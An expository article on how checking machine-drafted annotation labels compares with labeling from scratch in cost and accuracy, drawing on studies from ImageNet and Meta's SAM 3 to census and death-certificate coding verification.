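# Checking machine-drafted labels compared with labeling from scratch

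## What does each interface ask the annotator to do?

Data annotation means attaching labels to items such as sentences, photographs or survey answers. Developers use the labels to train and test machine-learning models. Statistical offices do the same kind of work, which they call coding, when they turn people's written answers about their jobs into tables. Traditionally, a person read the item, consulted the guidelines and wrote down a label. In many projects, a program now proposes a label for each item and a person reviews it.

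A draft label is a label that a machine or an earlier coder proposes before the annotator decides. Other terms for it in the literature include "pre-annotation", "suggestion" and "proposed label". Drafts are meant to save time, but an annotator may accept a plausible wrong label when they would have chosen the right one from scratch.

### One headline on three screens

For example, an annotator might have to file the headline "Chipmaker's shares fall after factory delay" under one of five topics: Politics, Economy, Technology, Entertainment or Sport. Under the guidelines, news about share prices belongs in Economy, whatever the company makes, so the right label is Economy, but a model has drafted the label Technology.

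In labeling from scratch, the annotator chooses a label from the item and the guidelines, without seeing a draft. The screen shows the headline and the five topics. Prodigy's *Text Classification*, a documentation page for an annotation tool, describes this as the fully manual workflow. If only one topic can apply, a single click selects it and submits the answer. The annotator can also press "ignore" to keep a confusing item out of the data. The reject button is mostly useful for damaged items, such as a text in the wrong language, because there is no proposed label to reject. The tool stores the headline, the options and the annotator's choice, which here is Economy. A label produced this way is an unassisted label, and it serves as the comparison for machine-drafted labels that an annotator has checked.

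In an accept-or-reject check, the annotator sees the headline with the label "Technology" and decides only whether that label is right. She can click accept, reject or ignore, and the other four topics need not appear. Prodigy stores the text, the draft label and an "answer" field containing "accept" or "reject". Our annotator rejects the label, which records only that the topic is not Technology. She may know that the right topic is Economy, but the interface gives her no way to enter it.

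In check-and-correct, the annotator accepts the draft or replaces it with another label. The draft may appear as an option already ticked in the list, or as a statement. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a statement. Participants checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a value "according to the AI", and they chose "Correct" or "Incorrect, Enter correct value". In the headline example, the annotator switches Technology to Economy and the tool stores Economy. Whether it also keeps Technology depends on the tool. If corrections overwrite drafts, the team can't work out afterwards how many wrong drafts its annotators caught.

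### From "which label is best?" to "is this label right?"

The item is the same on all three screens, but the question is different. *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2020) contrasts two versions: "What is the accurate class of the image?" and "Does the image belong to a specific class?" To answer the first kind of question, an annotator reading down the list of topics has to choose between Technology and Economy, using the rule about share prices. To answer the second, she only has to judge the label the model drafted. If that label is Technology and the story is about a chipmaker, it is plausible enough that she can say yes without considering Economy. Had the model drafted Economy, she might have said yes to that as well. Two mutually exclusive labels can therefore both pass, and the dataset ends up with whichever one the model proposed.

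ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, was labeled through this kind of checking. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) reports that ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name, showed annotators a description of the class with a grid of the photographs found, and asked them to select every photograph that contained such an object. The search query had already fixed the label, so annotators never chose between classes, and they did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and an annotator who sees a terrier and the name of one breed has little reason to reject the photograph unless she knows the other 23.

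Some designs fall between the two questions. Tsipras and colleagues follow the yes-or-no step with a second task, in which annotators see a short list of candidate labels and pick one for each distinct object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes showing annotators up to eight proposed labels per image and telling them to answer "yes" or "no" only when 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. A shortlist lets annotators compare some of the possible labels, but they don't see any that were left off the list.

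In check-and-correct, the annotator first decides whether the draft label is right, and she gets to the full list of topics only if she decides it is wrong. Accepting the draft takes a click, while replacing it means finding a better label. When she labels from scratch, choosing any of the five topics takes about the same effort. Beck and colleagues varied the effort of rejecting a draft by randomly assigning annotators either to enter the right value whenever they called a draft wrong or only to call it wrong.

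### What a rejection leaves undone

If an annotator only answers "no" to a draft label, the item still has no label. Hu and colleagues measure the difference in bits of information. Naming one of *C* equally likely classes supplies log₂ *C* bits, which is about 2.3 for five topics and 10 for ImageNet's thousand classes, while a yes-or-no answer supplies one. One bit is the most a yes-or-no answer can supply. If nine drafts in ten are right, a faultless answer supplies only about 0.47 bits on average, because "yes" was already likely.

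A correct "yes" also gives more information than a correct "no", because it supplies the complete label, while a "no" rules out only one class. After a correct "no", the headline still has four possible topics, and a photograph in ImageNet would have 999 possible classes. With only two classes, a rejection determines the label, so there is little difference between accept-or-reject and check-and-correct. A rejection is even vaguer for labels with internal structure. When the task is to mark names in a text, Prodigy's *Built-in Recipes* tells annotators to accept a suggestion that is fully correct and reject one that is entirely or partially wrong. A suggestion that misses one word of a name is therefore recorded the same way as one that is completely wrong.

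After an annotator rejects a draft, someone still has to supply the correct label. The simplest way is to send rejected items to another person for labeling from scratch. Beck and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which one group judges drafts and another corrects the ones it flags, so the judges don't save themselves any work by accepting. Prodigy has a separate workflow for names in text that merges accept and reject answers into the best analysis consistent with them, which a person then edits by hand until it is complete. Hu and colleagues skip the second step. They keep the "no" as a negative label and train their model to give the rejected class a probability close to zero. This is sensible if the aim is to train a classifier, but it doesn't help an editor who needs to know where the headline goes.

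### Two ways to be wrong about a draft

Suppose a model drafts topic labels for 1,000 headlines and gets 900 right. An annotator checks all the drafts, accepting 40 of the 100 wrong ones and rejecting 18 of the right ones.

| | Draft is right | Draft is wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotator accepts | 882 | 40 (undercorrection) | 922 |
| Annotator rejects | 18 (overcorrection) | 60 | 78 |
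| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Beck and colleagues define the undercorrection rate as the share of wrong drafts that the annotator accepts, and the overcorrection rate as the share of right drafts that she rejects. Here, she accepts 40 of 100 wrong drafts (40%) and rejects 18 of 900 right ones (2%). Each rate is a share of its own column's total. Dividing the 40 by all 1,000 headlines would give a reassuring 4%, but that figure barely measures how well she spots errors.

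She correctly accepted 882 drafts and correctly rejected 60, so 942 of her 1,000 decisions, or 94.2%, are correct. Yet 40% of the model's errors remain. Her score is still high because right drafts outnumber wrong ones nine to one and are easy to agree with. Accepting every draft unread would score 90%.

The overall share of correct decisions also depends on the quality of the drafts, even if the annotator's error rates stay the same. If a better model gives her 980 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, she accepts 8 of the wrong drafts and rejects about 20 of the right ones, and her correct decisions rise to 97.2%. Accepting every draft unread would score 98%, so with drafts this good, her checking does slightly more harm than good. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gave only the 97.2%.

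The share of correct decisions also differs from the share of correct labels. Under check-and-correct, the annotator gives all 78 rejected headlines new topics. The 18 whose drafts were right now have wrong topics, since only one topic can be right. The other 60 may now have the right ones, but Lyberg (1986) points out in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* that a checker can also replace one wrong code with another. If the annotator does so 15 times, the finished dataset has 73 wrong labels (these 15, the 18, and the 40 wrong drafts she accepted), down from 100. Under accept-or-reject, somebody else labels the 78 rejected headlines and may well restore the 18 correct topics. Under either arrangement, nobody looks at the 40 again unless the team also audits accepted drafts.

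The table doesn't show why an annotator accepted a wrong draft. She may not have read the headline, or she might have made the same mistake without a draft. The draft may also have swayed her, an effect psychologists call anchoring, in which a displayed value or label pulls the judgement that follows towards it. Some wrong drafts are borderline errors, close enough to the right label for a competent annotator to find them plausible. Technology is a borderline error for the chipmaker headline, but Sport would not be. The table also has no cell for omissions, where the draft leaves out something that should have a label, such as a pedestrian with no box around her in a street photograph.

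### Who decides which drafts were wrong?

Survey statisticians had names for the two ways of working long before language models wrote drafts. In dependent verification, as Lyberg describes it, coder A assigns a code and verifier B inspects it, then keeps or changes it. This is check-and-correct with a human draft. In independent verification, A and at least one other coder work on the same item without seeing each other's codes, somebody compares the results, and a rule such as the majority determines the final code. A version that takes less work brings in a third coder only when the first two differ. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, make the same distinction, based on whether the verifier has access to the initial outcome. They note that survey methodologists turned to independent verification because dependent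 verification missed errors. Independent verification involves a little more than labeling from scratch, since it takes at least two unassisted labels and a rule for combining them.

Independence also makes the two-by-two table possible. Sorting the drafts into its columns requires a reference standard, a set of labels that count as right. Lyberg judges a code against the written answer, even when that answer is false. If a dentist writes "brain surgeon" on a questionnaire, the coder who assigns the code for brain surgeons has coded correctly. Likewise, the right topic for a headline follows from its text and the guidelines, even if the newspaper printed the story on its technology page. Experts still disagree about hard cases, so Lyberg offers a working definition in which three or more experts code the same item and the majority's code counts as the true one. In the evaluation he describes,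 each expert coded without knowing the others' codes.

The reference standard has to come from people who did not see the drafts. Having an expert check the drafts would save money, but any wrong draft that both she and the annotator accept would be left out of the error count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the annotator accepts 40 of them, so the true undercorrection rate is 40%. If the expert accepts the same 40, her reference standard lists only the 60 wrong drafts that the annotator rejected, and the measured rate is zero. If she catches 20 of the 40, the standard lists 80 wrong drafts, of which the annotator accepted 20, and the measured rate is 25%.

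Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when they all saw the same draft. Two annotators who accept the same 922 drafts and reject the same 78 agree on every decision, including the 40 wrong ones. Now suppose two people label from scratch, each is wrong on a tenth of the headlines, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong topics. They would agree on only about 81% of the headlines, but they would give the same wrong label to just two or three in a thousand. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult headlines, so they would share more wrong labels than that, but a draft would not have caused them.

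A majority of coders working independently can also be wrong. Lyberg retells an example from the coding of causes of death, where one instruction assigns code 111 to a diagnosis and a later one changes it to 123 if a second diagnosis appears. If two of three coders stop at the first instruction, they will outvote the coder who read both. So a reference standard made without the draft can still contain errors, but not errors inherited from the draft.

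Comparing interfaces also requires labels made from scratch, because the reference standard shows which drafts were wrong but not what annotators would have chosen without seeing them. Suppose similar annotators, working from scratch, label the 100 headlines that had wrong drafts and choose the draft's wrong topic for 12 of them. Then seeing the draft accounts for about 28 of the 40 undercorrections, and the other 12 would probably have happened anyway.

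Collecting unassisted labels takes some planning because annotators can't unsee a draft. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels attributes of speakers in text, annotators made a first judgement before seeing the model's output. An expert later adjudicated a subset of items chosen for disagreement, so only the first judgements are unassisted. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, collected a small separate set of annotations without the proposed class that their annotators normally saw. For each object, they record the share of at least 11 annotators who chose each class, so they can compare the two settings even on objects about which careful people disagree.

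## How much time does checking save, and when does quality hold up?

Although a draft can spare the annotator some work, checking it and replacing it if it is wrong also take time. Checking is faster overall when

(time to check) + (share rejected) × (time to fix) < (time to label from scratch)

where each time is an average per item. Every item needs a check, but only the rejected ones need a fix. To find the break-even point, subtract the checking time from the time to label from scratch and divide by the fixing time. The result is the share of drafts she can reject before she would have been better off without them.

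### Why a box saves more time than a topic

Suppose an annotator takes 5 seconds to check a machine-drawn box around a car and 30 seconds to draw one, whether from scratch or to replace a bad draft. Checking saves time as long as she rejects fewer than (30 − 5) / 30, or 83%, of the boxes, so even a poor detector is worth using. If she rejects one box in ten, she averages 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 8 seconds per box, nearly four times as fast as drawing them all.

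Now suppose the annotator is choosing a topic for a long article. She takes 45 seconds to read it and check the draft topic, 54 seconds to read it and choose a topic herself, and 20 seconds to replace a rejected draft. Checking saves time if she rejects fewer than (54 − 45) / 20, or 45%, of the drafts. If she rejects one in ten, she averages 47 seconds per article, 13% less than the 54 seconds she would take without drafts. Even if every draft were correct, she would still need 45 seconds per article.

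The annotator has to read the article whether she checks a draft label or chooses her own, which limits how much time a draft can save. However good the drafts are, the maximum speedup is the time to label from scratch divided by the time to check, which is a factor of 6 for the box and 1.2 for the article. The box gains more because drawing it takes up most of the labeling time, while choosing a topic takes only a few seconds after reading. In one experiment, suggestions from a language model saved annotators no time.

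The time per fix also depends on who makes it. The 20-second figure applies when the person who rejected the topic also replaces it, while she still remembers the article. If a colleague labels the rejected articles from scratch instead, each fix takes 54 seconds and the break-even point drops from 45% to 17%.

The rule leaves out one-time work, such as adapting a model to the task or labeling an unassisted sample for comparison. It also counts every accepted draft as finished, even if it is wrong. An annotator who misses errors rejects fewer drafts, so she looks faster than a careful colleague, and someone who accepts every draft without reading it looks fastest. A timing result therefore means little without a measurement of the same work's accuracy.

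### Yes-or-no checks on names and boxes

Accept-or-reject checks predate language models by many years. Ganchev, Pereira and colleagues (2007), in *Semi-Automated Named Entity Annotation*, used them to mark names in text. A program called a tagger proposed stretches of text that might be names, and an annotator accepted or rejected each one. The researchers chose a tagger with high recall, meaning that it finds most of the real names but usually also proposes many false alarms. High recall suits a yes-or-no interface because the annotator can dismiss a false alarm with a "no" but cannot add a name that the tagger missed. Her effort then depends mainly on how many candidates she has to read for each real name. Ganchev and colleagues conclude that their approach can reduce the effort of extending a small starting corpus by up to 58%.

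Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, went further and labeled objects in photographs without anyone drawing or correcting a box. They started with 3,550 training photographs whose object classes they already knew. A program proposed one box per class in each photograph, and five trained annotators pressed 1 to accept or 0 to reject. They were to accept a box if its overlap with the object's true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Accepted boxes were final. After a rejection, the program retrained its detector on the accepted boxes, ruled out locations that overlapped heavily with the rejected box, and proposed another.

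A check took 1.6 seconds on average. Papadopoulos and colleagues took their drawing times from published figures for crowdworkers on a different dataset, who needed 26 seconds per box, or 42 with quality control. A rejected box only required another check, so the method would be faster than 26-second drawing as long as an object needed no more than 16 checks. The annotators spent 5.8 hours in total, or about three checks per box, compared with an estimated 33 to 53 hours to draw the boxes.

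The boxes were less accurate than hand-drawn ones, though. The final box located the object correctly in 83% of the photographs. A detector trained on the results scored 45% on mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure for detectors, compared with 51% for one trained on hand-drawn boxes. Checking can still be worthwhile when annotation time is limited. In the same 5.8 hours, the annotators would have drawn far fewer boxes by hand, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a detector trained on that smaller set would have scored only 30% to 33%.

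The annotators agreed about boxes that clearly fitted or clearly missed, but differed on boxes near the 50% threshold, which also took longer to judge, at about 2.2 seconds each. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that 14.8% of "yes" judgements and 8.5% of "no" judgements were incorrect, so the annotators were slightly too lenient. These are apparently shares of the answers given, so 14.8% is not an undercorrection rate. The researchers argue that the mistakes did little harm to the detector because most involved boxes that roughly covered the object. This argument would not apply to someone who needed exact boxes.

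In another version, annotators who rejected a box also had to give the reason, for example that it covered only part of the object. These reasons guided the program's search, so it needed fewer checks. But each check took 2.4 seconds, the total time rose to 7.7 hours, and the resulting detector was no better.

### Checking masks at Meta

Meta still uses accept-or-reject checks, on a much larger scale. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the training data for a model that finds every object matching a short phrase, such as "yellow school bus". Each object's label is a mask, the set of pixels the object covers. Drawing a mask by hand takes much longer than drawing a box.

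One model proposes phrases for an image, and another drafts the masks. An annotator then rejects any mask that does not match the phrase, has holes or covers the object badly, and accepts the rest. A different annotator checks whether the accepted masks cover every matching object in the image. If they do, the image is finished for that phrase. Otherwise, it goes to a correction stage, where an annotator clicks on the missing objects and an older segmentation model turns the clicks into masks. At any stage, annotators can throw out a phrase that is too vague to mask or that they still can't decide about after looking it up.

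People did all the checking at first. After they had checked 4.3 million image-phrase pairs, the team trained a version of Llama 3.2, one of Meta's language models, to do both checks, and moved its annotators towards corrections and difficult cases.

Carion and colleagues timed four workflows on the same images of food and drink, a subject they had kept out of the models' training data. The table gives seconds per image-phrase pair. The last column is an average for Meta's own mix of data, in which 88.5% of phrases match nothing in the image.

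| Workflow | Phrase matches an object | Phrase matches nothing | Average for Meta's mix |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People mask everything by hand | 236 | 71 | 90 |
| People edit draft masks in one step | 205 | 70 | 86 |
| People check the masks, then correct | 207 | 30 | 50 |
| AI checks the masks, then people correct | 152 | 6 | 23 |

Giving annotators draft masks to edit saved only 4 of the 90 seconds that manual labeling took. Splitting the work into two narrow checks and a correction stage saved 40 seconds, but nearly all of that saving came from phrases that matched no object. When a phrase did match an object, human checking and correction was only 12% faster than manual labeling. If half the phrases in a dataset matched an object, the human pipeline would be about 1.3 times as fast as manual labeling, compared with 1.8 times for Meta's mix of phrases.

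An annotator working by hand needed 71 seconds even when there was nothing to mask. Carion and colleagues explain that unfamiliar foods and drinks take research, because an annotator can't rule out a "pastille" until she knows what one looks like. A draft mask does little to shorten this research, which is another form of reading time.

They conclude that all four workflows produce annotations of similar quality, because the AI verifiers match or beat human ones. To compare the verifiers, they took items that several people had checked, set one person's answer aside, and compared both that answer and the AI's with the majority answer of the rest. All of these people were checking the same draft masks, so the comparison shows that the AI can stand in for a human checker, but not how checked masks compare with masks that people make from scratch.

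On video, checking drafts took longer than labeling from scratch. For phrases that matched something in the video, annotators working by hand took 2,307 seconds per pair of video and phrase, while those who started from drafts and checked them took 3,221, about 40% longer. The second group produced 9% more masklets, which are masks that follow an object from frame to frame, but still took about 27% longer per masklet. Carion and colleagues think the drafts drew attention to places where objects might be, but took more time to check and correct than they saved.

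### Editing a draft of a whole image

Another approach is to give one annotator a complete draft and let her decide what to change. *Fluid Annotation* (Andriluka, Uijlings and Ferrari, 2018) describes an interface that does this for labeling every object and background region in a photograph. A model first labels the whole image. The annotator can then relabel a region, remove it, move it in front of or behind another, or add a new one by clicking and scrolling through outlines the model has prepared.

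Two expert annotators tried Fluid Annotation on 20 images. On the first ten, one used Fluid Annotation while the other drew polygons in LabelMe, a standard tool. They swapped tools for the other ten, which kept one person's general speed from favoring either tool. Images took 175 seconds on average with Fluid Annotation and 507 with LabelMe.

The drafts account for only part of this threefold difference, because Fluid Annotation also lets annotators choose from ready-made outlines instead of drawing them. Andriluka and colleagues separated the two effects in a simulation. After 50 small actions, such as clicks and scrolls, a simulated annotator who started from the model's draft had correctly marked 74% of the regions, compared with 63% for one who started from an empty image but could choose from the same outlines.

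Reading time also limits the speedup here. With Fluid Annotation, the annotators spent 66% of their time, about 115 of the 175 seconds, between actions, looking at the image and deciding what to do next. Even if every edit had been instantaneous, they would have been only 4.4 times as fast as with polygons.

There is little evidence on quality. Labels made with Fluid Annotation agreed with LabelMe labels on 66% of pixels and with the dataset's original labels on 69%, while LabelMe labels agreed with the originals on 65%. Andriluka and colleagues conclude that Fluid Annotation is on par with the other methods. But any two methods disagreed on about a third of the pixels, so a modest bias towards the drafts would be hard to detect. Andriluka and colleagues also note that most disagreements were between similar labels, such as "wall-concrete" and "wall-other", and these are the cases where a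 plausible draft might sway an annotator. This could also explain the slightly higher agreement with the original labels, since the model that produced the drafts was trained on other images from the same dataset.

### Grammar, with a balanced design

The most careful of these comparisons, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), examined whether annotators labeling the grammar of Czech sentences would simply accept an automatic parser's choices. For every word, an annotator had to choose the word it depends on and one of 25 types of relation, such as subject or object. The parser had got both right for about 91% of words on similar text.

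They prepared eight texts of 1,250 words each and split four annotators into two pairs of balanced experience. For each text, one pair corrected the parser's output while the other worked from scratch. The pairs swapped roles from text to text, so everyone used both methods without annotating any text twice. Some texts also came with automatic rule checks, an existing annotation of the sentences' meaning, or both.

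With no other help, annotators who started from the parser's output got the dependency and the relation right for 95.0% of words, compared with 94.5% for those working from scratch. Both figures have a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so they are indistinguishable. Mikulová and colleagues report that working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long.

Adding up everyone's minutes gives a ratio of about 1.4, not 1.7. The published figure looks like an average of separate ratios, in which large savings by a fast annotator count for more than they do in the total. The speedup also varied widely among the four annotators. One took 630 minutes from scratch and 260 with the parser's output, which is 2.4 times as fast. Another went from 845 minutes to 740, a saving of only 12%. A team with four different annotators could easily have seen a much larger or smaller effect.

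For planning purposes, Mikulová and colleagues estimate that parsing the text first and using all the other help would cut the work on a two-million-word corpus from 5,400 hours to 3,400. The drafts alone do not account for the full 2,000 hours saved, because the estimate also includes the effect of the other help.

The reference standard was fairly good. The people who wrote the guidelines compared all four annotations of each text and settled the disagreements. Two of the four always came from annotators who had not seen the parser's output, so the comparison could still reveal a parser error accepted in the other two.

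Annotators who saw the parser's output also agreed with each other more. Their agreement on relations was 0.99, compared with 0.96 for labeling from scratch, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Mikulová and colleagues attribute this to the parser's influence on the annotators' judgements, which did not reduce overall accuracy.

### Pathology reports and gene names

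Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, measured how machine-drafted labels affected labeling time on Australian pathology reports. Two annotators with postgraduate medical qualifications marked names, dates, addresses and other details that could identify a patient. The team randomly divided 2,100 reports into three sets of 700 and handled each set differently. The table shows the hours spent.

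| Arrangement | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Settling differences together | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Annotator 2 reviews Annotator 1's work | 24.65 | 4.5 | 8.25 | 37.4 |
| Both work from scratch | 25.9 | 19.55 | 9.75 | 55.2 |
| Both correct a program's drafts | 10.8 | 7.2 | 9.75 | 27.75 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, since in both cases the two annotators went through every report separately. With drafts, Annotator 1 needed about 56 seconds per report instead of 133, and Annotator 2 needed 37 instead of 101. The time they spent working separately fell by 60%, but the total fell by only half, because settling their differences took just as long as it did without drafts. The cost rule has no term for the time spent settling differences, so a team that labels everything twice should add one.

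Jonnagaddala and colleagues treated the program's setup time as minimal, although they had extended its dictionaries to recognize Australian names and places. On a set of 700 reports, a few days of such work would cancel the 27 hours saved. The random split makes the three sets of reports comparable, but practice would still favor whichever arrangement came last.

The paper is inconsistent about quality. Its abstract calls drafts "not reliable in terms of quality" compared with having one annotator review the other's work, but its discussion says there was little difference. The team scored quality from 0 to 1 by how closely each annotator's labels matched a final version. The average was 0.971 with drafts, 0.966 from scratch and 0.978 when Annotator 2 reviewed Annotator 1's work. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant.

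However, the same two annotators produced the final version by combining their labels and discussing the conflicts, so comparing labels with it could not reveal a wrong draft label that both had accepted. When Annotator 2 reviewed Annotator 1's work, Annotator 2 scored 0.9999 against the final version. This shows that the final version was almost identical to the reviewer's, not that the reviewer was almost never wrong. Other team members independently verified 5% of the annotations, which would catch a frequent error but could easily miss a rare one.

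The timing test of tagtog, a web tool for marking up scientific articles, has a weaker design. In *tagtog*, Cejuela, McQuilton and colleagues (2014) report that two curators, who extract facts from papers for databases, each marked gene names in 20 articles by hand. The tool learned from those articles and drafted labels for 20 others, which the same curator then corrected. One curator, an expert on maize genes, took 6 hours 34 minutes by hand and 4 hours 5 minutes correcting drafts, about 1.6 times as fast. The other, who marked fruit-fly genes and was not an expert in this kind of work, went from 9 hours 19 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes, about 1.9 times as fast.

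Both curators labeled by hand first and with drafts second, so they had already practiced on 20 articles when they started using drafts. Cejuela and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the tool may explain some of the gain. The two batches also contained different articles, and the second could have been shorter or mentioned fewer genes. The non-expert gained more, which may be because drafts help beginners most or because beginners improve most with practice. A better test would train the tool on articles labeled by someone else, so that half the curators could start with drafts. The timing test also didn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether the curators were checking the drafts quickly or just accepting more of the draft labels.

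Another experiment in the same paper hints at the second possibility. A curator reviewed and corrected tagtog's labels on 99 articles, and 82% of the distinct genes the tool had listed for each article were right, judged against the corrected labels. The team then retrained the tool on 119 articles instead of 20 and tested it on 20 new articles that the curator had marked by hand. This time only 45% of the genes it listed were right. Cejuela and colleagues link the fall to names that appear only once in an article, and their other measure, which counts every mention of a gene, improved over the same period. The articles were also different. Still, the fall is what one would expect if the curator had accepted labels in the first test that she or he would not have produced unaided.

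### Could these studies have detected a small bias?

Where quality seems to have held up, the conditions were favorable. Mikulová and colleagues used experienced annotators, detailed guidelines and a parser that was right about nine times in ten. The OpenDeID annotators went through five rounds of training on 50 reports each, and could start only once their agreement had passed 0.8. Andriluka and colleagues used experts. A team that hires crowdworkers, gives them a page of instructions and shows them drafts from an untested model can't assume it will get the same result. These experiments also don't show which condition matters most, because none of them compared results with and without the training or the guidelines.

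They were also small, which limits what they can rule out. In Mikulová and colleagues' study, annotation was 0.5 points more accurate when annotators had the parser's output and no other help. If we treat the two accuracy figures as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 2, so the study can't rule out a loss of about one point. In a corpus of two million words, one point is 20,000 words. If the parser gets 9 words in 100 wrong, annotators could lose a point by accepting just one more of those nine errors.

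Pooling all four levels of help gives a firmer answer. Average accuracy was 95.9% with the parser's output and 95.3% without it, and the same calculation makes a loss of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. For these four people, then, the drafts probably did not reduce overall accuracy. (The standard deviations reflect the choice of text more than the choice of annotators, so other people might fare differently.)

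Overall accuracy can rise even as the labels become biased towards the parser that drafted them. A draft can prevent careless slips on easy words but make annotators more likely to accept the parser's mistakes on hard ones. Suppose that in every 100 words it prevents two slips and leads annotators to accept one extra mistake. Accuracy rises by one percentage point, but the corpus now contains more of the parser's mistakes. Using that corpus to compare parsers would give this one an unfair advantage.

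To detect whether seeing a draft biases annotators toward its mistakes, a team has to compare checked and unassisted labels only on items where the draft is wrong, which takes a lot of data. Suppose annotators choose the draft's wrong label 12% of the time when working from scratch and 17% of the time when they see the draft. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a team needs about 770 items with wrong drafts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 7,700 items per condition if 90% of drafts are right, and more than 38,000 if 98% are right, so the bias gets harder to measure as the drafts improve.

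Mikulová and colleagues may already have enough data to examine the parser's errors separately. Their eight texts contain roughly 900 such errors, if the parser did as well as it had on similar text, and two people annotated each of the affected words in each mode. They scored all the words together, but they have published the individual annotations, so someone could still score these words separately.

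## Do checkers miss errors that independent coders find?

By the 1960s, when clerks drafted the codes, statistical offices were already counting the errors that checkers missed. In a census, one clerk assigned code numbers to people's occupations and industries, and a second clerk checked them with the first clerk's numbers in view, a method called dependent verification. Lyberg recounts that Statistics Sweden more or less took this method for granted until 1967, when it tested its own verifiers after hearing of evaluation results from the US Bureau of the Census.

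Error rates of 10% to 20% were not unusual for occupation and industry, so there were plenty of errors to find. Many of these errors cancel out in national totals, because a miner coded as a driver offsets a driver coded as a miner, but they don't cancel out in a table of people who changed jobs. Lyberg cites a 1965 study of the Swedish labor force in which only 40% of the apparent moves between major occupation groups were real, and the rest were coding errors.

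### What the Swedish verifiers left in place

For the 1967 test, three especially skilled coders each recoded a sample of 1965 census forms that verifiers had already checked. The code that at least two of them chose became the reference, and an expert decided the cases where all three differed. Lyberg then compared the reference with the codes before and after verification. The table gives the counts for two questions in one of the four subsamples.

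| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codes compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 | 80 |
| Wrong after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction in errors | 53% | 34% |

Verification removed 53% of the 19 errors in a question that almost everyone coded correctly. It removed about a third of the errors in the industry question, which even the skilled coders found hard (all three agreed on only 86% of the codes). With only 19 errors in the easy question, the 95% confidence interval for the 53% runs from about 29% to 76%, so the verifiers may have been no better at that question.

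The verifiers may also have spotted more than 27 errors, even though the total fell only from 80 to 53, since some of their changes may have been wrong. Lyberg adds that the comparison probably makes verification look less effective than it was, because it counts a code as wrong even when one of the three skilled coders had chosen it.

Even so, Statistics Sweden came to use 50% as a rule of thumb for the share of wrong codes that a verifier leaves unchanged. Much later, Lyberg and colleagues got a similar result in a coding experiment of their own, in which control coders missed at least half of the errors. (In a separate experiment on housing lists, checkers did better, adding 81% of the missing units.)

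### Why some offices hid the first code

The US census used independent verification in 1960, with three coders and a majority vote. In 1970 the American and Swedish censuses both used a third coder only when the first two disagreed. This saves a lot of work. All three of Lyberg's skilled coders agreed on 86% of the industry codes, so any two of them would have needed a third for at most 14%.

When answers were on paper, an office had to keep coders from seeing each other's codes. It could have each coder mask the code before passing the form on, which was clumsy, or copy every form, which was expensive. Lyberg preferred to have the coders write their codes on separate sheets. Independent verification was still slower and more expensive than dependent verification, and supervisors took longer to find out that a coder's work was getting worse. Because of the cost, Sweden used independent verification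 for only part of its 1970 census.

The US National Center for Health Statistics introduced independent verification of its medical coding for deaths in 1970, then switched to dependent verification for the 1973 data to speed up the work. According to *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980), the measured error rate was 2.5% in 1973 and 3.2% in 1974, when the Center returned to independent verification. The staff and coding instructions were virtually the same in both years. Harris and French take the difference as evidence that the 1973 verifiers missed errors, and it is hard to think of a better explanation.

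The Center's routine for independent verification covered 10% of the records. A production coder gave each medical condition in a batch of 2,000 to 4,000 death certificates a number from a standard classification of diseases. Two sample coders then each coded the same 10% of the batch without seeing her codes or each other's, and a computer compared the three sets. When two coders agreed, their code became the preferred one and the computer counted an error against the third. When all three differed, it counted an error against each of them. If the production coder's error rate exceeded 5%, a fourth coder recoded the whole batch. Otherwise, nobody reviewed the other 90%, so the sample measured the errors in a batch but most of them went uncorrected.

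*A Model-Assisted Approach for Finding Coding Errors in Manual Coding* (2021) reports that the usual practice for open-ended survey answers is to double-code a random subset. The paper proposes spending any extra budget on answers that a statistical model predicts are likely to be miscoded. This should find more errors per hour, but the error rate among those answers would overstate the rate in the whole dataset.

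### Six coders for each death certificate

Harris and French wanted to know how accurate the Center's error rates were. From the 472 lots that the staff had processed between July 1974 and March 1975, they chose 30, including some with high error rates and some with low ones. The 10% samples from these lots contained 8,973 death certificates and about 27,700 condition codes. Three people had already coded each certificate during normal work, and the study added three more.

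| Coder | Codes she could see |
|---|---|
| Production coder | None |
| Two sample coders | None |
| Dependent verifier | The production coder's |
| Adjudicating expert | The production coder's and one sample coder's |
| Independent expert | None |

The dependent verifiers were the ten coders with the lowest error rates, excluding those already chosen as experts. The six experts were four supervisors and two coders with exceptional records. All six worked in both expert roles, in lots assigned at random, and no expert handled the same lot twice. This allows a comparison of how the same people judged the production coders' work when they could and could not see earlier codes.

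The study produced four estimates of the production coders' error rate.

| Method | Estimated error rate |
|---|---:|
| Independent expert, adjusted for her own mistakes | 4.27% |
| Majority vote of three independent coders | 3.75% |
| Dependent verifier, adjusted for ambiguous codes | 3.67% |
| Two independent coders, with the adjudicating expert settling differences | 3.05% |

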